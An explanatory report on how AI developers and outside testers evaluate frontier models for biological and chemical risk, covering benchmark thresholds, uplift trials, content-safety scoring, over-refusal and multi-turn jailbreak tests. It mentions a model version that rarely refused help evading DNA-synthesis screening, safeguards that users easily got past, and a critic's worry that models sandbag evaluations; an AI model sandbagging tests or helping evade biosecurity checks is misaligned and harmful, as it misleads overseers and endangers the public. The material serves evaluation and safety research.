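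OpenAI later reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. GPT-6.2 is also newer than the model that scored zero, and designing a protein differs from choosing among five. Still, the same family of models did very badly on one protein test and well on another, so a low score on a single proxy is weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying ability.

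None of the four current tests measures the other bottleneck, creative ideas. OpenAI began to explore it in a pilot described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science gave a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at producing such ideas and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The panel was very small, and OpenAI did not publish the specific findings because they might be dangerous.

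Turner also quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests:

- Bio-Probe uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology. OpenAI grades how well each method works separately from how new it is.
- Sequitur Research asked the model to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms in a simulation, with no human guidance once it had started.

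The Sequitur test most closely matches the part of the Critical definition about working without human intervention. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it, so even a very good result would not trigger a predetermined response. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have.

### What SecureBio found

SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, also tests models before release. It evaluated several versions of Astra, and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off so they would not block answers.

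Astra scored 57.8% when SecureBio ran the virology test itself, the highest result SecureBio had seen. OpenAI also published the other scores in its card. Astra was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on a test of very rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%).

Astra improved more clearly on tasks it had to carry out on a computer. SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pathogen questions and the rare-knowledge test alone would have suggested that Astra was no more capable in biology than its predecessor.

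SecureBio also tests whether a model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored nearly the same on average (0.728 and 0.726), but Astra produced the first response to get full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. Experts who reviewed the response had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether it would work in practice.

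SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on the next model, describes mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct step up. The more important finding was that an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused requests about evading DNA checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the external safeguards would probably have protected the public product anyway.

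SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. That was enough time to find a failure in refusals and retest it, but a determined attacker would have much more time after the release.

### What remains unknown about chemistry

All ten tests in the Astra card's overview of biological and chemical risk, including the two retired ones, are about biology, because OpenAI prioritizes biological threats as the more severe. A pathogen can spread from person to person, while a chemical agent mostly harms the people exposed to it.

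Other evidence shows the same focus on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model intended for life-science research, lists medicinal chemistry among the tests of beneficial capability, but the eight tests under biological and chemical risk are again all biological. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 2025, it also focused its threat models on biology, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

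Biology tests can partly stand in for chemistry tests. A model good at troubleshooting one kind of laboratory work will probably be good at related kinds. Biology and chemistry also share a risk level, so a model rated High because of biology is also rated High for chemistry. A separate chemical test at this level would probably not have changed Astra's classification.

But it doesn't show how much Astra would help a novice with a chemical weapon, or whether that help is growing faster or slower than its help with biology. The gap is more serious at the Critical level, where the four tests concern proteins, viruses and mutations. A model could fail all of them and still be very good at designing new toxic chemicals. Red-teaming might reveal that ability, but OpenAI has no chemical score to compare with a threshold.

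### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the tests that seven developers had published by July 2025. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of chemical and biological risk for Claude 4 Opus, including question sets, red-teaming by experts and a trial with human participants. The institute rated the level of detail as high for Anthropic and moderate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1.

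Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic reported evaluations for chemical and biological weapons and other severe risks, and concluded that, overall, the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. This kind of comparison saves effort and is persuasive if the stronger model was safe enough. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better in one narrow area of biology, so the comparison needs to include specific biological tests.

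In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biology test run with these safeguards on would therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic has also narrowed its definition of the most dangerous capability, which concerns novel weapons. The definition used to cover significant help to threat actors in general, but the Opus 4.8 card describes a model that can functionally replace scarce, world-leading experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new definition is strictly harder to meet and assumes that a lack of top experts is the only bottleneck that matters.

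He seems right that the new definition is narrower. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team, without matching the best virologist in the world, could count under the old wording but not under the new one. Developers choose the bottleneck before they test, so a wrong choice could make a dangerous model look safe even if every test worked perfectly.

Google DeepMind relies more on automatically graded question sets than OpenAI or Anthropic does. In the model cards that the research organisation Epoch AI examined for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. This fits Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which describes the domain as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "information risks". Question sets are well suited to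 testing what information a model can provide, but less suited to testing whether it can guide someone through months of practical work.

Google DeepMind also divides its results between documents. It says the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) provides essential information about the model, including its safety performance. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, the model cards only summarise these evaluations, and the full results are in separate safety reports.

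### Do the question sets measure danger?

One of critics' two main complaints about question sets is that the tests saturate, meaning that most models do so well that the tests stop distinguishing between them. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that OpenAI's o3 already scored 43.8% on the virology test, well above the 31% threshold that OpenAI used for Astra in September 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Passing the threshold therefore no longer shows much about how recent models differ.

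OpenAI accepts part of this complaint. It thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring both. A test can stop being useful well below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous or if models refuse to answer them, so TroubleshootingBench could be near saturation even though Astra's unadjusted score was only 48.44%. Retiring both would leave only two of OpenAI's current tests for the High level, and Astra passed one and failed the other.

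A more serious criticism is that answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory. A person has to recognise what went wrong, describe it accurately to the model, and carry out the advice by hand. The question sets don't test these steps, because they give the model a clear description of the problem, written by an expert. An analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, offers some evidence that this matters. It found that models had frequently given novices incorrect advice during a laboratory study, and that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

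Question sets still have advantages. Epoch AI points out that they are the only type of evaluation whose scores people can easily compare across developers and over time. Readers can also look at example questions to judge what a score means, which is much harder with a short summary of a red-teaming exercise.

The developers mainly reply that they do not need proof of danger before they act. OpenAI treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and says that further laboratory studies could change this. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of concern. If the question sets exaggerate the risk, the harm is mostly that models refuse some scientists' requests when they should have answered them.

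This is a good reply for the High level, but not for the Critical level. When OpenAI is unsure whether a model is High, it adds safeguards. But when Astra scored below the thresholds on the Critical tests, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. If a Critical test underestimated the model, the result would therefore be weaker protection. The Critical tests also have the newest methods and the least certain thresholds.

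In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz worries that models may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. He notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than before on the High tests and made small overall gains on the Critical ones. He doubts that GPT-6.2 should count as Critical in biology, but is not confident that it shouldn't.

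## Do trials with people show that models help novices?

Trials go beyond question sets by testing what people can do with a model's answers. The results so far are mixed. Novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In the laboratory, researchers have found no clear improvement, but their trials were too small to rule out an important one.

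### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the novice in a threat model and randomly divide them into two groups. The treatment group gets the AI model and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts with much more skill, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI model. The control group is essential because someone who writes a good plan with a chatbot might have written an equally good one with a search engine.

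Experts who score the results should be blinded, meaning they do not know which participants had access to the model. Otherwise, an expert who expects AI to help might score those participants more generously.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as uplift. If they compared the groups on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). They could present that false alarm as the main finding. To prevent this, researchers can pre-register a trial by recording its main measure and method of analysis before it starts.

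A trial can still understate uplift if people in the control group get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists several ways this can happen. Search engines now include AI-written answers, participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours, and people in different groups may share what they have learned.

### Early trials of attack planning

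In early trials, participants planned a biological attack on paper and experts judged the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these trials. In one published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). This p-value means that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

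OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, half experts and half students. Those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those without it, and the difference was not significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. In a trial with 30 people the same year, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

Anthropic's results changed in 2025, when it reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each group. In groups this small, one unusually able participant could change the ratio a lot. The result still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

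### Amazon's trial

Gupta and colleagues also report Amazon's own trial, which was much larger and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, each of whom planned an attack as a fictional adversary. For most domains, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Amazon divided them into three groups:

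- The crossover group planned for six hours without the model, then came back for four hours to revise the same plans with it.
- The control group planned without the model and did not come back.
- The treatment group had the model from the start.

Amazon used this design to measure two kinds of help separately. "Generative uplift" is help with creating a plan, measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. "Revisionist uplift" is help with improving a plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

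At least two technical experts and two experts in subjects such as terrorism or law enforcement scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They rated the plan's accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success as a percentage.

Amazon defines material uplift as how much the model increases an adversary's capability beyond what other public tools make possible. An improvement counts as material only if it is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and equals at least 10% of the scale. That is one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on an estimate of success. The minimum size excludes trivial improvements, which can be statistically significant in a large enough trial. At least one measure has to meet both conditions, for new plans and for revised ones.

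Amazon found material uplift only for radiological plans.

| Weapon type | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

"Expert-level" means that a plan's instruction was as good as that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience teaching non-experts. The share of plans rated expert-level exceeded Amazon's 10% threshold in all four domains. In chemistry, experts gave this rating to 69% of the model-assisted plans, but the plans' technical quality was not materially better than that of plans people made with a search engine. Expert-level instruction alone is therefore poor evidence of uplift.

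The delivery thresholds come from historical records of how often plotters got as far as using a weapon or, in the nuclear case, kept stolen material from being recovered. They are lowest where past attackers failed most often. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to the use of an agent, so the radiological threshold was 7%. The radiological plans would have fallen short if Amazon had held them to the biological threshold of 26%. The main result would still be the same, because delivery is measured separately from material uplift.

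### How far to trust Amazon's result

The measure of revisionist uplift may overstate how much the model helped people improve their plans. The crossover group had four more hours as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra time.

The radiological result is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's own rule, which requires uplift in both creating and revising plans. Gupta and colleagues describe significant technical uplift for radiological plans written from scratch, but do not describe the same for revised ones. A smaller inconsistency is that the groups in their table add up to 531 participants rather than 527. They call the study a randomised trial, but describe only how they balanced the groups by experience with language models.

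Amazon tested its own model and developed the criteria with co-authors from another organisation, Nemesys Insights. Outside researchers could check the result more easily by repeating the trial, but few could recruit hundreds of participants and 67 experts.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are experts' guesses. For biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the operational experts put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which was below its 4% threshold. That choice is defensible because an attack needs both sound science and competent execution, but such a wide gap suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

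After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested, but does not give the new scores, so readers can't tell by how much it passed.

### The largest laboratory trial

A good written plan might still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do the practical work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

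The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the treatment group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Four of them admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

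The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the participants with models, 5.2% (four people) did so, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues therefore found no evidence that models helped novices complete all three.

The partial results look better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the treatment group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner at this task. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and the treatment group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

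Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The interval includes a moderate reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if there had been more successes.

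### Could the trial have detected a doubling?

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose models really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 76 and 77 people in the groups, that would mean about five successes against ten. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

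The trial was more likely to miss a doubling than to detect it. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of about two standard errors, or roughly 9.5 points. The expected gap is only 6.6 points, so the test would detect the doubling in only about 27% of such trials. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided exact test, which looks only for improvement, but this would raise the figure to only about 29%. They calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect.

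Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling with the two-sided test. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, with 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group finishing, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

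A modest improvement in each task could matter to someone assessing the risk, because together such improvements can roughly double a novice's chance of completing every task. If a novice had a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be 6.4%. If each chance rose to 50%, it would be 12.5%. The tasks in the trial were not independent, and Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the full sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

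The main result is therefore poor evidence that models have no effect, though it is better evidence against a very large effect, since the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds if there was one.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Participants had to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

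A gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time if the model had no effect. The researchers also helped people who got stuck. After two attempts, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The control group's count after two attempts is unclear because the successes the paper describes add up to two, but the total it gives is three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers argue that uplift studies should focus on describing such interactions in detail, because participants vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure for significance tests to be useful.

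Description can help developers find out where a model gives useful or misleading advice. But developers also need to estimate the size of the uplift to decide whether it reaches a threshold. Hong and colleagues combined the two approaches by tracking progress through individual steps as well as final success.

Anthropic also ran a controlled laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues. A trial that small could easily miss even a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

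### Large uplift on computer-based tasks

Models helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and tasks from eight sets of tests, including SecureBio's virology questions. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The ten without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while the 47 with technical backgrounds each worked in only one of these ways.

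Zhang and colleagues report that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of roughly three and a half times. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

On the virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on questions about human pathogens, but not on a test of molecular biology. Models did not help on a long virology design task. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave participants the key research paper, so the control group did not have to find it.

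The models often did better alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Participants did not always recognise a good answer or know when to rely on it. This suggests that a trial with inexperienced users can understate how much a model would help someone who used it well.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. The models were from 2025, and developers have since changed their safeguards, so this figure does not describe current products.

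### Why trials and question sets disagree

The computer-based and laboratory trials both gave novices leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models probably do not explain the large gap between their results. But the tasks were very different, and Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why good answers might not lead to success in a laboratory.

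In a question set, an expert has already described the problem, but novices must describe it to the model themselves. They may also struggle to spot mistakes in the response. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Mistakes like these can waste days of laboratory work, whereas a wrong answer in a question set loses one mark.

Tacit knowledge is also difficult to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them.

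There is only limited evidence that better use of the models would have helped. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the treatment group never uploaded an image to one. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Hong and colleagues conclude that high scores on question sets may overestimate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models let novices do work that used to require trained specialists. They think developers and governments should either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger safeguards.

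Both conclusions could be right about different parts of the process. Models can make information much easier to find and interpret while helping much less with practical skill. If practical skill is the main obstacle for novices, as OpenAI assumes in its virology test, the laboratory trial is the more relevant evidence. It suggests that question sets made the models of mid-2025 look more dangerous than they were when novices used them. If an attacker could avoid most of the practical work, such as by paying someone else to do it, the computer-based results would matter more.

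Trials with novices also leave out people who have some expertise. Amazon excluded them because it wanted to know whether a model could enable people who were not already a threat. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who wanted to work with pathogens might benefit more than a beginner, because she could already follow a procedure and notice when something went wrong. Novice trials therefore provide little evidence about whether a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, which includes help for experts.

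### Trials with newer models

The laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with newer models. Ten people used the company's Beam model and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

This comparison fits Reflection AI's test for risk, which is whether a new model adds materially to the danger from comparable open-weight models. But it cannot show how much either model helps novices beyond what an internet search would, because the two groups would perform about equally well even if both models helped a great deal. The baseline would also rise with each new model, unlike the fixed baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large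 one without any single release appearing to add much.

Large laboratory trials are also hard to fit into a release schedule. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published their results about six months later. SecureBio, by contrast, had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Unless developers give researchers access much earlier, the results of trials this long will mostly describe models that newer ones have already replaced. Even during Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5, in the sixth week, and the researchers added it to the models that participants could use.

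## How is content safety tested?

Developers can check thousands of a model's answers for harmful content before a release, because the harm they are looking for is usually the answer itself or something close to it. A laboratory trial takes months because the harm it concerns is several steps away from the model's answer.

Content tests measure how a model behaves, which affects how the developer sets it up for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting covers the vast majority of use. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting.

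### From a written policy to a score

The developer starts with a written policy on what the model must not produce, divided into categories. Testers collect prompts for each category and give them to the model. A grader then marks each response against the policy, and the score is the share of responses that pass.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores for GPT-5.5 and its predecessor:

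| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% |

A pass means only that the response contained nothing the policy disallows. A cold, unhelpful reply to someone in distress could therefore pass.

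GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor in six of the nine categories, but OpenAI considers the two models on par because most of the declines were not statistically significant. The table does not give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores in the August card (94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6%) match three, four and five failures out of 53. If the set is that small, one failure changes the score by almost two points, and a model that scored 90.6% could have a true pass rate on such prompts of about 80% to 96%.

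### How a grader lowered the hate score

The hate score fell from 94.3% to 86.8% for a different reason. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

A grader needs to consider the request as well as the response. For example, someone might receive a hateful message in a language she can't read and ask a chatbot what it means. An accurate translation will be hateful too, so a grader that looks only for hateful words will mark it as a failure, although the model has helped the target of the abuse. The same words would break the developer's content policy if the model had written them to attack someone.

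OpenAI left the score in the table and explained it in a note. It did not publish a corrected score, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than GPT-5.4 on the remaining prompts.

Graders can also make the opposite mistake and pass a harmful response. These errors are probably harder to find, because a developer has much more reason to investigate a sudden fall in a score than a rise. One solution is for people to check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

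### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI built these tests from difficult conversations because its models had come close to perfect scores on an earlier set. Hard prompts make differences between models easier to see, but they can favour newer models. If two models are equally good but fail on different prompts, a test built from the older model's failures will make the newer one look better.

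To estimate how often harm occurs, a developer needs prompts that represent ordinary use. In a pilot for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again for GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final response for each. A program then labelled the new responses.

For harassment, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might break the policy. On the hard prompts, the model failed 17.8% of the time, more than 300 times as often. Both figures can be accurate because they cover different sets of conversations, but only the 0.056% is an estimate of how often the model produces harassment. At that rate, a product that generated 100 million responses a day would produce about 56,000 possible violations.

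The estimate leaves out the filters around the model, so OpenAI expects the real product to do better. The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one, which may not be true if the new model can do more. The new model writes only the last response, so the test can't show how the conversation would have developed if the new model had written the earlier responses too.

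OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own past conversations. An unbiased method should have produced about the same rate of violations as the originals, but the two rates differed. OpenAI warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

Grader errors also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 0.01% of responses are harassment, and the grader flags all of them plus 0.05% of the harmless ones. The reported rate would be about 0.06%, and five out of six flagged responses would be harmless. On a hard test set where the model fails 18% of the time, the same grader's false alarms would barely change the reported rate.

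### Safe completion and over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these tests but would be useless, so a safety score means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Developers can easily cause over-refusal by accident. If a model learns to avoid violent words, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. Even a low over-refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

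Safe completion is partly a way to reduce this problem. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI described it as its latest approach to safety training. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, the model can list the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, without explaining how to make as much toxic gas as possible.

To measure both kinds of failure, testers need a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that look suspicious. One model might handle 99% of the harmful requests safely but refuse 20% of the harmless ones, while another handles 97% safely and refuses 2%. Which model is better depends on how bad each kind of failure is, and the answer might differ between sexual content involving minors and questions about medicine.

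The choice is easier if a new model improves on one measure without getting worse on the other, which is called a Pareto improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports such an improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add excessive or judgmental warnings, which can make an answer little more useful than a refusal.

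By contrast, GPT-5.5's table of content scores has no matching column for over-refusal. Without one, readers can't tell from a small fall in a safety score alone whether the model became more dangerous, or became more willing to help with borderline requests and occasionally went too far.

### Harm that develops over a conversation

Some responses are harmful only because of what came before them. A chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" once may be comforting, but if it says so every night to someone who has stopped seeing his friends, it may be encouraging him to depend on it.

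OpenAI tests content safety in long conversations using simulated users, which are programs that play the part of a person talking about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user reacts to the model's responses, so a poor response early on can make the later conversation worse. OpenAI makes these users realistic but adversarial. The grader checks every response, not only the last one.

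The score is the share of individual responses that comply with the policy, which can make failures look rarer than they would to a user. A model that encourages self-harm in just one of its 20 responses in a conversation scores 95% on that conversation. If a model scored 90% and its failures were independent, a conversation with ten responses would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one failure. The true chance is likely to be lower because failures probably cluster in certain conversations.

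In these tests, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, a statistically significant fall from the 96.7% scored by the model it was replacing, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The company released the model and said it would continue to investigate the difference.

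Both results can be right. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they might have found a weakness that few real people encounter. The online experiment might also have been too small to detect an increase in something so rare. Without knowing the experiment's size, it is hard to tell how much reassurance it provides. Finding out how such conversations affect the people who have them requires a separate impact study.

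OpenAI also tests whether a model can recognise an unstated risk. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it writes scenarios in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention. A user might complain about a former colleague and, much later, ask when that colleague's office closes. The question is ordinary by itself, but the model should connect it to the earlier complaint and try to calm the situation.

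A model that is too suspicious will treat an angry but harmless person as a potential attacker, so these tests also need to include harmless conversations that start the same way as the harmful ones. Warning signs may also be spread across several conversations, so OpenAI also runs the tests with "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that combines these signs. Astra improved on its predecessor in all of these tests.

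### Tests for users under 18

Teenagers get stricter limits than adults, so testing those limits requires a separate policy and a grader that applies it. OpenAI first published separate results for teenagers in its August system card. The test prompts came from some of the most challenging conversations in its products.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
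| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

The models did worst on eating disorders. This may be because a request for a strict diet can look like an ordinary question about fitness, while a request for sexual content is usually obvious. Even after the improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one in five of the hard prompts in this category.

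OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and the earlier models on these tests. If that includes the 17-point rise in the eating disorders score, the set of prompts must be small. The later Astra model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and challenges.

These scores apply only when the product identifies the user as a teenager. OpenAI applies the stricter rules to people it knows or predicts to be under 18. If it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she gets the adult rules, however well the model does on the teenage test. A full assessment would also need the error rate of the age prediction.

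### When a model has to withstand every attempt

A person who wants harmful content can keep trying, so OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% if the attacker tries 1,000 times. A score for this kind of test therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

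Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while one who repeats a failed idea will do worse. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same between attempts, but a developer can suspend an account after repeated attempts. The score from a test of the model alone does not reflect the effect of suspensions.

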